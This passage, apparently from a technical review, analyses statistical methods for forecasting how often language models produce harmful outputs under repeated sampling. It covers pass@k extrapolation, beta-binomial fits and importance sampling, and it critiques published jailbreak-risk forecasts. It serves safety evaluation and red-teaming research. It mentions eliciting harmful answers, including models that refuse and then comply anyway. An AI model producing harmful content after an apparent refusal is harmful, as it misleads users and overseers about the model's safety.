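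The most common method estimates pass@k for every k up to k₀, fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, and extends it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points aren't independent. For a single input with some failures and some non-failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others. The points also have very different variances. With p = 0.01 and 100 outputs, the variance is about 2,300 times larger at k = 100 than at k = 1 (own calculation from their formulas). Some data sets may not follow a power law at all, and where one exists, it usually holds only at values of k too large for a small test to reach.

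The last problem can cause large errors. Suppose that nine in ten inputs have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest have a density proportional to p^(−0.8), so that b = 0.2. R(k) is 53% after one attempt and 14% after ten. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes forecasts 0.25% after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 1.5% (own calculation). The forecast is too low because the line mostly reflects the evenly spread group and misses the slower decline in the other group.

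In the benchmark tests, the regression often forecast pass rates above 1, partly because of the choice of curve, and Kazdan and colleagues cut these forecasts back to 1. As written in the paper, the equation makes pass@k itself a power of k, so it can grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a power law to −log(pass@k), which can never give a pass rate above 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show how their curve would have performed.

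Schaeffer and colleagues proposed the second method, which fits a distribution to the estimates p-hat. It sorts inputs into bins on a logarithmic scale, with all the zeros in the lowest bin, and chooses the beta distribution (a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, here with an adjustable upper limit) whose bin probabilities best match the counts. The bins are needed because the density has no usable value at p-hat = 0. In tests on synthetic data, this method recovered b with about a tenth of the relative error of least-squares regression. But it treats every p-hat as if it were p, so it has the sharp-limit error described earlier for values below the detection floor.

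Kazdan and colleagues demonstrated a bias by simulating 10,000 inputs, with true p uniform between 0 and 1, and sampling 100 outputs for each. The binned fit put far too much weight near zero. This error makes a fit underestimate pass@k at large k, and the method consistently did so on the benchmarks.

They blame bins that are wider for smaller values, which is puzzling, because bins of equal logarithmic width are narrowest near zero. The edge of the lowest bin may matter more. With uniform p, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about 1% of inputs have a count of zero. About 1% of inputs do belong in the lowest bin if it ends at 0.01, but only 0.01% do if it ends at 0.0001. In the second case, matching the observed 1% with a density proportional to p^(b−1) would require b = 0.5 instead of 1, which would raise the forecast of R(1,000) from 0.1% to 2.8% (own calculation).

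### The beta-binomial model

The third method, which Kazdan and colleagues propose, fits the counts directly. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(b−1) · (1 − p)^(c−1), and that S is binomial given p. The first parameter is the exponent b from the power law, since the other factor is close to 1 near zero. Averaging the binomial formula over all values of p gives the beta-binomial distribution:

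P(S = s) = k₀! / (s! (k₀ − s)!) · B(s + b, k₀ − s + c) / B(b, c)

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Evaluators choose the b and c that maximise the product of these probabilities over all inputs. The forecast is then R(k) = B(b, c + k)/B(b, c).

Suppose evaluators sample two outputs for each of 100 inputs. Eighty inputs never fail, ten fail once and ten fail twice. The beta-binomial model reproduces these shares exactly with b = 0.097 and c = 0.55. Under the fitted distribution, inputs with no failures have an average p of 0.037. The model forecasts that about five of those 80 will fail at least once in two further attempts, and that R(k) will fall to 44% after 1,000 attempts. Assigning p = 0 to all 80 would instead keep R(k) at 80% indefinitely (own calculations).

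By Bayes' rule, the values of p among inputs with zero counts follow another beta distribution, with parameters b and c + k₀. This distribution moves towards zero as k₀ grows but never reaches it.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds approximately even if the original distribution isn't beta. If its density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure probabilities of inputs that haven't failed in many attempts (k₀) approximately follow a beta distribution with parameters b and k₀ + 1. Their average is about b/k₀. For b = 0.35 and k₀ = 100, this is 0.0035, compared with the rule-of-three limit of 0.03 for a single input. About 80% of these inputs would fail at least once if evaluators extended the test to 10,000 outputs each (own calculations).

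The same result gives a simple way to measure b. Meir and colleagues make one attempt at every input, discard the inputs that succeed, and repeat with the rest. In round n, the share of the remaining inputs that succeed is about b/(b + c + n), so its inverse rises linearly with n, with slope 1/b. For Llama-3.1-8B on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, fitting a line to the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, matching the 0.34 from the pass@k curve.

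They also prove that this order solves more problems for a given number of attempts than working on each problem until it is solved. When b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite. If a large pool is worked through one problem at a time, the number solved grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power b. Taking one attempt at each problem in turn makes the growth linear until the pool runs out. Likewise, an evaluator who keeps repeating an input that rarely fails will find fewer failing inputs for the same number of attempts.

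Early stopping biases p-hat but not the beta-binomial fit. Kazdan and colleagues note that choosing the next attempt based on past outcomes multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve b or c, so the best-fitting values stay the same. The same is true of stopping at the first success, so the beta-binomial could be fitted to the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues without the separate distribution that Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

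### How accurate the beta-binomial forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues combine the fit with dynamic sampling, which gives the next attempt to the input with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by choosing the input with the fewest attempts. In a simulation with 64 inputs and uniform p, they forecast pass@1,000 from 256 attempts in total. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points (own calculation).

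| Fit | Equal attempts per input | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Binned estimates | 17 | 5 |

The choice of fit matters more here than the sampling plan, but the test favours the beta-binomial model because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with b = c = 1. The typical error of 0.4 points is also several times the true share of inputs that remain, R(1,000), which is about 0.1% for a uniform distribution. Mistakes of this kind barely change the squared error in pass@k.

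On the benchmarks, the beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the true values across models and data sets, and for some models their mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods. Only the beta-binomial fit used dynamic sampling in that comparison, and Kazdan and colleagues say that the benefit of dynamic sampling alone is hard to isolate in these data. Their reference values come from 10,000 attempts per problem, which is too few to test the beta-binomial model on inputs with p well below 0.0001.

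As the number of attempts grows on a fixed set of inputs, the fit converges to the beta distribution that best matches the true values of p, but its forecast can still be wrong if the true distribution has a different shape. The two groups also disagree about how flexible the distribution must be. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a good fit required an adjustable upper limit on p, because the largest p in many of their data sets was only 0.01 or 0.1. Kazdan and colleagues found that an adjustable limit didn't improve forecasts. Both findings can be true, since forecasts for large k depend mainly on the lower end of the distribution.

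### Inputs with p exactly zero

A beta distribution gives every input some chance of failing. If a share w of the inputs has p = 0, R(k) levels off at w and the power law can describe only the other inputs. Levi allows for this by multiplying pass@k by a constant, which is the highest value pass@k can reach.

Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 inputs, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0, so the true pass@1,000 is 50%. With equal numbers of attempts per input, the beta-binomial forecast was too high because the model could not distinguish impossible inputs from difficult ones. With two outputs per input, fitting the model to the expected counts would give a forecast of 98% (own calculation). Dynamic sampling brought the forecast to the true value much faster, because almost all its attempts soon go to the inputs that never succeed. Kazdan and colleagues also tried adding a point mass at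 p = 0 to the model.

Such a lump can be impossible to confirm from the counts. In the example with two outputs per input, 80 inputs never failed, ten failed once and ten failed twice. A test set in which 77.5% of inputs have p = 0 and the rest have p = 2/3 fits these counts as exactly as the beta distribution does, but gives an R(1,000) of 77.5% instead of 44% (own calculation). With k₀ outputs per input, the counts give information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k₀. More outputs per input would separate these two explanations.

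True zeros are rare at temperature 1.0, but a very small p can have the same effect. An input with p = 10⁻⁶ has only a 0.1% chance of failing in 1,000 attempts, so it effectively belongs in the lump for a forecast at that scale. In ten million attempts, it would almost certainly fail. A lump fitted to a short test therefore makes a model look safer than it is if users can make enough attempts, but leaving the lump out can greatly overstate how many inputs will ever fail.

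## Importance-sampling estimates and their own heavy-tailed errors

With plain sampling, measuring a failure probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes a million outputs. Importance sampling can give an estimate from a few hundred. Evaluators draw the outputs from a second model, the proposal, which fails more often than the target model, and correct for the difference. But a few outputs can dominate the corrected estimate. Most estimates can then be too low while a handful are far too high, and a tail fit uses only the highest estimates.

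### Weighting the outputs of a proposal

For a fixed input, let P(x) be the probability that the target model produces output x, and G(x) the probability that the proposal does. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x) over all failing outputs. Evaluators draw k outputs from the proposal, give each failing output the weight w(x) = P(x)/G(x), count every other output as zero, and average:

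p-hat = (1/k) · (sum of w(x) over the sampled outputs that failed)

On average, a failing output x contributes G(x) · P(x)/G(x) = P(x) to the estimate, and adding up P(x) over all failing outputs gives p. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing output that the target model can.

The proposal does affect the variance, which is

(1/k) · (sum of P(x)²/G(x) over all failing outputs − p²)

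If w̄ is the average weight of failures drawn from the target model, the relative standard error is √((w̄/p − 1)/k). With plain sampling, every weight is 1 and the expression becomes the binomial formula. The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight then equals p and the variance is zero, but nobody knows how to sample from this proposal directly.

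A proposal that makes every failure more likely by the same factor is nearly as good. If p = 0.0001 and every failure is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal, a tenth of the outputs fail and each failure has a weight of 0.001. With 500 outputs the relative standard error is 13%. Plain sampling would need about 560,000 outputs to match that (own calculation). Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe why it is hard to get close to this. A proposal has to raise the probability of every kind of failure, and by similar factors. If it raises the probability of only some kinds, the other failures have very large weights.

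### Choosing the proposal

Angell and colleagues start from a modified model that fails more often and bring it closer to the target model in two ways. At each token they mix the two models' probabilities, giving the target weight α_mix. After a set number of tokens they switch to the target model. Mixing limits the ratio P/G for a single token to at most 1/α_mix, and after the switch the ratio is exactly 1.

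This leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the modification, the mixing share and the switching point. A stronger modification produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven. To balance the two, they use the cross-entropy method, which searches for the proposal closest to the ideal one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average of log G(x) over failures drawn from the target model.

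Because such failures are rare, they also estimate that average by importance sampling. They generate outputs with randomly chosen settings, weight the failures, and pick the settings that give the highest weighted average of log G(x). They do this on 10% of the requests and use the resulting proposal for every request. The selection therefore reflects only the kinds of failure that appeared in those outputs.

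### Accuracy tests

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal outputs with brute-force estimates from 10,000 plain outputs for the 313 harmful requests described earlier. The two estimates were close for most requests. When they compared proposals using 500 outputs each, the proposal chosen by the cross-entropy method had the lowest mean squared error for every target model. They also tested two models for sycophancy and hallucination on 20 prompts per trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

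Importance sampling reportedly matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are reportedly enough for probabilities on the order of 0.0001. With that gain, 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones, giving a relative standard error of 100% to 140% at p = 0.0001 (own calculation). Such an estimate can distinguish 0.0001 from 0.01 but not from 0.0002. The error would be smaller if the gain is larger for rarer failures, as the sycophancy tests suggest.

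The comparison leaves out every request with a brute-force estimate of zero, which by the counts given earlier is nearly three quarters of the requests for Phi-4 and more than four fifths for Olmo-3-7B. Including them could have revealed the errors that most damage a tail fit. An importance-sampling estimate of 0.01 for a request that never failed in 10,000 plain outputs would clearly be wrong, but it could still enter the top ten.

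Angell and colleagues also raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value, which hides the size of the largest underestimates. The brute-force values are imprecise too, as the wide interval for ten failures in 10,000 outputs showed.

These tests don't check the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹². If it came from 1,000 outputs, the weights of all the failures added up to 5 × 10⁻⁹, so every harmful answer in the sample was at least 200 million times less likely under the target model than under the proposal (own calculation). The target model could still produce some other harmful answer far more often.

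Angell and colleagues also checked the high estimates. For each request, they took the paraphrase with the highest of 25 importance-sampling estimates and drew 200 plain outputs for it. They report that the two sets of estimates agree, again after leaving out zeros. For every model, at least 31% of the worst paraphrases failed at least once in the earlier 100-output test, so many of the high estimates were real. The rest could include paraphrases whose estimates were high by chance as well as ones with a small p, and the published shares don't separate the two.

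### Two kinds of failure

Suppose harmful answers to an input come in two types. In type A the model complies from the first sentence, and in type B it begins with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. The proposal makes type A much more common and type B less common.

| Failure | Target probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Type B | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 9 |

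The true p is 0.001. Among 500 outputs from the proposal, about 50 are type A, and together they add 0.0001 to the estimate. The expected number of type B outputs is only 0.05. In 95% of runs none appear, and p-hat is about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. In almost all the other runs exactly one appears, which adds 9/500 and raises p-hat to about 0.018. The estimate is correct on average. The proposal fails 100 times as often as the target model, but the variance of p-hat is about eight times what it would be with 500 outputs sampled directly from the target model (own calculations).

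Suppose a test set contains 1,000 such inputs, all with p = 0.001. By chance, about 49 of them have at least one type B output and therefore an estimate of 0.018 or more. The ten highest estimates all come from this group. An input with a true p of 0.015 that the proposal covers well would rank below all 49.

On average, about one of the 1,000 inputs has two type B outputs and an estimate of 0.036. With one estimate at 0.036 and nine at 0.018, the Gumbel-tail method forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.22 for a million inputs, more than 200 times the true value. In about 30% of test sets, no input has two type B outputs, so the ten estimates are almost equal and the forecast is about 0.018 (own calculations).

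A proposal that samples type B even more rarely can make the forecast too low instead. If its probability of type B were 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.0001, only about 5% of test sets with 1,000 inputs would contain a lucky draw. In the rest, every estimate would be about 0.0001 and the forecast would be ten times too low. When a test set did contain a lucky draw, the estimate for the input that produced it would be 18, which is impossible for a probability (own calculations). The formula does not keep p-hat below 1, so the Gumbel-tail method would again need a cap.

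The cross-entropy method might not prevent this. If it used the true probabilities, it would rank the unmodified target model above the proposal in the table. But if the outputs used for selection include no type B failures, it ranks the proposal higher, because only type A failures enter the average (own calculation). Randomly chosen settings help a little, since the milder ones stay close to the target model, but type B failures are rare under those settings too.

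A different kind of mixture limits the overestimates but does not remove the problem. If evaluators let the target model write one output in ten from start to finish, no weight can exceed 10, whatever the length of the output. In the example, this reduces the weight of type B from 9 to 5, but 91% of runs would still contain no type B failure (own calculations).

### Output length and sample size

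A model's probability for a whole output is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the two models multiply. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give an example that amounts to tossing coins. If each token is one of two words, and the target model chooses the first word 70% of the time and the proposal 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.4 for the first word and 0.6 for the second. The average squared weight is then 1.16 to the power of the number of tokens, which is 4.4 after ten tokens and 2.8 million after 100 (own calculation from their formula).

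The same growth is a problem in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on outputs from an earlier version of it. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), the standard remedy is to correct each token separately, which avoids the long product. This approximation may be acceptable for training, but an estimate of p needs the probability of the whole output. Angell and colleagues switch to the target model after the first tokens, which is a better remedy here because it stops the product from growing and introduces no bias.

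Chatterjee and Diaconis also show how many samples are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Let D be the average of log(w(x)/p) over failures drawn from the target model, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. They prove that about exp(D) outputs are necessary and sufficient for p-hat/p to be close to 1, with a margin that depends on how much log w(x) varies. Plain sampling has D = log(1/p), so it needs about 1/p outputs. The two-word example, which estimates the total probability of all outputs, needs about 3,700 outputs for 100 tokens and 14 million for 200 (own calculation).

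The margin matters when different failures have very different weights. In the two-type example, exp(D) is about 3,600, but 70% of runs with 3,600 outputs would still contain no type B failure (own calculation). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate rule with an exact condition. It shows that p-hat/p converges to 1 if and only if w(x)/(kp) converges to zero for a failure x drawn at random from the target model. A typical failure must therefore add only a small fraction of p to the estimate when it appears in the proposal's sample. With k = 500, one type B output adds 18 times p. Evaluators would need 90,000 outputs to reduce that to a tenth of p, and the relative standard error would still be 30%, compared with 11% for plain sampling (own calculation).

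Beh and colleagues also point out that a proposal with failure rate g gives an estimate of exactly zero with probability (1 − g)^k. A low g is therefore a clear warning, but a high g is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the two-type example, g is about 0.1, so an estimate of zero is practically impossible, yet 95% of the estimates are too low by a factor of ten. Angell and colleagues obtained more non-zero estimates from 500 proposal outputs than from 1,000 plain ones, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of accuracy.

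In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the token ratios by sampling only from the target model. They start many outputs with equal shares of the total probability and pause at set points to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to fail. They copy texts in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drop some in the others, and adjust the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the sum of the shares of the texts that failed. They prove that this estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, and it can't exceed 1 because the shares add up to 1.

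The estimate can still make large jumps when the grouping misses a kind of failure. Suppose 500 texts are spread evenly over ten groups and one group holds 99% of the probability, so each of its 50 texts has a share of about 0.02. If the texts in that group go on to fail independently with probability 0.001, about 5% of runs contain such a failure, which adds about 0.02 to the estimate (own calculation). The error is almost the same as in the two-type example, although this method uses no proposal.

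### Effective sample size and its blind spot

Evaluators usually check an importance-sampling estimate with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of outputs when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the weights under the proposal.

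The formula can use only the weights in the sample. In the two-type example, a run without type B has about 50 failures of equal weight, so the effective sample size among failures is 50, the highest possible value. The run's standard error is 0.000013, so the true p is almost 70 standard errors above the estimate. In a run with one type B output, the effective sample size falls to 1. If evaluators discarded every run with a low effective sample size, they would keep only the runs whose estimates are ten times too low, and the average estimate would no longer be correct (own calculations). Yang and colleagues, who use the effective sample size to adjust their proposal, accordingly describe it as a measure of observed stability.

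Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this objection for the estimated variance. For any tolerance, they give a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however badly the proposal fits. That size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But they also show the effect in the two-word example with 100 tokens, where the estimated standard deviation makes the estimate look more accurate than it is.

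They suggest instead checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. This worked in the two-word example. They also give a counterexample, similar to the two-type case, where a single outcome holds about half of the target's probability but the proposal rarely produces it. In the two-type example with 5,000 outputs, 61% of runs have no type B, and the largest share in those runs is about 0.002 (own calculation).

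In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor guide to the required sample size, because the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. Their view is reasonable for a single estimate, but a tail fit uses the ten largest of perhaps 1,000 estimates, so errors that occur in 1% of runs can account for all ten.

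Published accuracy figures can leave out rare, large errors. Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. They warn that a limited number of repeated runs may miss these errors, which dominate the mean squared error. They therefore report how close 95% of runs come to the true probability, in orders of magnitude. For events below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, a small older model, this error bound averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, with 128 samples per estimate. Plain sampling would almost always return zero with so few samples. But the measure excludes the worst 5% of runs, and 5% of 1,000 inputs is 50, five times as many as the fit uses.

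### Which tail the fit measures

Write each estimate as p-hat = p · W, where W is its relative error and averages 1. A result called Breiman's lemma describes the tail of such a product. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives the conditions. If p has a power-law tail with index α, W is independent of p, and the average of W raised to a power slightly above α is finite, the product also has index α. Far enough out,

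share of estimates above t ≈ (average of W^α) · (share of inputs with p above t)

If W has the heavier tail, the product has the same tail index as W. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) notes that when both factors have the same index, the product has that index too. A tail fitted to importance-sampling estimates therefore reflects whichever has the heavier tail, the inputs or the weights.

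If the inputs have a heavier tail than the errors, the errors change only the level of the curve. Suppose every estimate has the relative errors of the two-type example, so that W is usually 0.1 and occasionally 18 or more. The table shows the factor by which these errors would inflate the share of inputs above a threshold (own calculations).

| Tail index of p | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
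| 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 17 |

For α = 1 the curve is correct on average, because the average of W is 1. But about nine in ten of the inputs above any threshold are there only because their probabilities were overestimated (own calculation), so the estimates would give the right number of dangerous inputs but mostly identify the wrong ones. The forecast is too high for a steeper tail, where the overestimates outweigh the underestimates, and too low for a flatter one, where the underestimates matter more.

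If the weights have the heavier tail, the fitted slope is wrong too. For example, with a true index of 2 and an error index of 1.5, using a hundred times as many inputs would raise the largest estimated p about 22-fold, while the largest true p would rise only tenfold (own calculation). If the weights follow a power law, averaging more outputs per input does not change the index of W, because a single huge weight still dominates the average.

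Real weights are often closer to lognormal than to an exact power law, because the log of a weight is a sum over tokens. If log W is normal with standard deviation s, the tail of W near the level that one estimate in 1,000 exceeds resembles a power law with index 3.4/s, or 1.7 when s = 2 (own calculation). All powers of W have finite averages in this case, so by the lemma the inputs determine the tail's shape far enough out, but the top ten of 1,000 estimates may not be that far out.

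The limit also never applies exactly, because no true value exceeds 1 and any estimates above 1 come from large weights. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) gives a version of the lemma that requires only an upper bound on the tail, but it gives only an upper bound on the product's tail.

Assuming that the error is independent of p is a stronger assumption. Angell and colleagues use one proposal for all requests, and it probably covers some better than others. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the theorem to certain dependent factors, with applications to insurance. When failure probabilities are estimated by importance sampling, unlike plain sampling, nobody can tell from the estimates alone how the error depends on p. Uneven weights can make a heavy tail look too flat, whereas plain sampling usually makes it look too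 steep, as shown earlier.

### Probabilities over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also applied importance sampling to the inputs themselves, to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, the problem mentioned earlier. Each token has a single probability over all inputs, so there is no tail of per-input values to fit. They used three small models and eight kinds of random text, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion runs. A reference value of 10⁻⁹ is therefore based on only about four occurrences and has a relative standard error near 50% (own calculation).

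They compared two importance-sampling methods, which search for inputs that trigger the token, with two that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate. Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat plain sampling. They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − log r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 (own calculation). Because an estimate of zero has no finite loss, they first replaced each method's estimates x with a·x^c + b, fitting the constants using known true probabilities.

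*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that evaluators would not have those true probabilities in practice. It proposes a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. On the same benchmark, without the fitted curve, the importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens because they found no triggering input. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods never gave zero but tended to overestimate. A new method, which approaches the rare event in stages within the model's internal values, had less bias but more scatter between tokens.

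The ranking of the leading methods depended on the penalty. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, the new method came first for two models and tied for first on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method that overestimates came first. Neither score measures how the errors would affect a fitted tail. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would leave the slope of a power law unchanged, even if the estimates scored badly. But the extrapolation method overestimated the rarest events most. If per-input estimates had that pattern, the small values would move closer to the large ones and the fitted tail would be too steep.

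## What forecasts from sampled probabilities have shown

Jones et al. and Angell et al. each tested forecasts based on sampled probabilities and reported that the forecasts were accurate. But each team used the same kind of sampling to make its forecasts and to measure the outcomes, so an error that affected both the forecasts and the measurements could go unnoticed.

### Forecast errors with exact probabilities

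Forecasts also have errors when every p is exact, and those errors are the baseline for judging the effect of noise. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries and computed each query's exact probability p of producing one harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 separate deployment queries, and did this for two Claude models of the time and their base models. They measured the log error, which is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so a log error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

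The table lists their average log errors for all the tests with exact probabilities. The keyword is the one informative word in the harmful sentence, and the multiple-choice tests cover power-seeking and similar traits.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence (m = 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword | 0.80 | 3.7 |
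| Worst-query risk, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For the harmful sentences, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If this last figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average (own calculation).

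Part of this error comes from the small evaluation set, since the average Gumbel-tail error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Part is unavoidable because the largest p among n queries is random. None of the error is sampling noise in the estimates of p.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of a forecast from exact scores into three parts. The first is random error from chance differences between the evaluation and deployment inputs, and its distribution differs between models only in scale. The second comes from curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the fitted line and too high if it is lighter. The third is the underestimate, described earlier, that occurs when the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of input.

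They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, from the WildChat collection, with p as the exact probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. These errors occurred without any noise in p, so an evaluator whose forecast from sampled probabilities is too low can't assume that noise is the cause.

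### The repeated-sampling experiment

Jones and colleagues tested sampled probabilities in only one experiment, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the same topics and counted the outputs that contained the topic's keyword. They generated queries with two sets of instructions, one of which made jailbreaking harder by requiring every query to include the harmful question itself.

They first screened the topics by sampling ten outputs for each of 100 queries per set of instructions. They kept a topic only if its largest estimate was below 0.5, because a developer hardly needs a forecast when a query already fails half the time. The screen was noisy too. If all 100 queries had p = 0.2, there would be a 96% chance that at least one failed five or more times in ten, which would exclude the topic (own calculation).

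The main experiment used 100 sampled outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 per query where fewer than ten queries had a non-zero estimate. Increasing the sample to 500 lowers the smallest possible non-zero estimate from 0.01 to 0.002. For an input that fails with probability 0.002, it also raises the chance of seeing at least one failure from 18% to 63% (own calculation).

The rule doesn't guarantee ten non-zero estimates in each evaluation set. If 100 of the 10,000 queries on a topic had non-zero estimates, an evaluation set of 1,000 would contain about ten of them and a set of 100 about one (own calculation). Jones and colleagues made forecasts from sets as small as 100 and do not say how they treated sets with fewer than ten. The choice of substitute for zero can change a forecast more than tenfold, as the earlier examples showed.

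The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. The paper gives their average absolute error as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix, and one of these is presumably a misprint. The baseline forecast, which was the largest evaluation estimate, had an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47. The Gumbel-tail method therefore predicted much of the growth in the measured maximum. Log-normal forecasts are not available for comparison because many of the estimates were zero.

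They also looked at cases where the largest estimate was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of these, and its average log error was 0.15. A fixed guess of 0.71 has a log error of at most 0.15 for any value between 0.5 and 1 (own calculation), so the average error is less impressive than it looks. However, that guess relies on knowing that the maximum exceeded 0.5, and the forecasts were made without that information. The 75% is more informative, but Jones and colleagues don't report how often a forecast exceeded 0.5 when the measured maximum was below 0.5.

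For behaviour frequency, the average log error was 0.76, close to the 0.80 for exact keyword probabilities. The exact tests included forecasts only when the measured frequency was below 1/m, where m is the evaluation size. If the same rule applied to behaviour frequency, every measured frequency with a finite log error lay between 1/10,000 and 1/m. Always guessing the midpoint of that range on the log scale would then give an error of at most 0.5 for m = 1,000 and 1.0 for m = 100. Averaged over the four evaluation sizes used, this maximum error is 0.75 (own calculation). The exact tests covered a range ten times wider, so an error of 0.80 is stronger evidence of forecasting skill there.

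Averaging the forecasts from different evaluation sets on the log scale reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.52. In the exact tests, it reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38. Averaging removes errors that differ between evaluation sets but leaves errors that they share. The smaller improvement in the sampled experiment could therefore be a sign of bias from sampling noise, although that experiment also had fewer queries from which to form separate sets.

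### Why the errors are not comparable

The log error for worst-query risk was 0.17 with sampled probabilities and 1.7 with exact ones. The experiments measured different behaviours, so this difference doesn't mean that sampling helped. The sampled probabilities were for using a keyword anywhere in an answer, and the exact ones were for producing one exact sentence, which is far less likely.

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates ψ, and the same error in ψ produces a much larger log error in p when p is small. Since −log p = e^(−ψ), overestimating ψ by 0.3 multiplies −log p by 0.74. This raises p = 0.3 to 0.41, a log error of 0.14, but raises p = 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, a log error of 1.6 (own calculations). The difference in scale alone could explain the tenfold gap.

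The sampled forecasts also extrapolated less. With exact probabilities, the deployment sets were 10 to 900 times as large as the evaluation sets. With sampled probabilities, Jones and colleagues combined evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries with deployment sets of 1,000 to 10,000. In ten of the sixteen combinations, the deployment set was at most ten times as large as the evaluation set, including one in which the two were equal in size (own calculation). It is unclear how they tested the largest deployment size, since a set of 10,000 would leave no queries for a separate evaluation set.

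The multiple-choice tests are a fairer comparison because their exact probabilities are also large. When the largest evaluation probability was at most 0.5, the Gumbel-tail forecasts had an absolute error of 0.14 and a log error of 0.19. These are close to the errors in the sampled experiment, even though the multiple-choice forecasts extrapolated further. Sampling noise therefore appears to have added little error, provided the measured outcomes are accurate.

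### Noise in the measured outcome

In the sampled experiment, the "actual" worst-query risk was the largest p-hat among the deployment queries, so it is subject to the winner's curse, just like the estimates used in the fit. If noise raises the forecast and the measured maximum by similar amounts, the two will agree even though both are too high.

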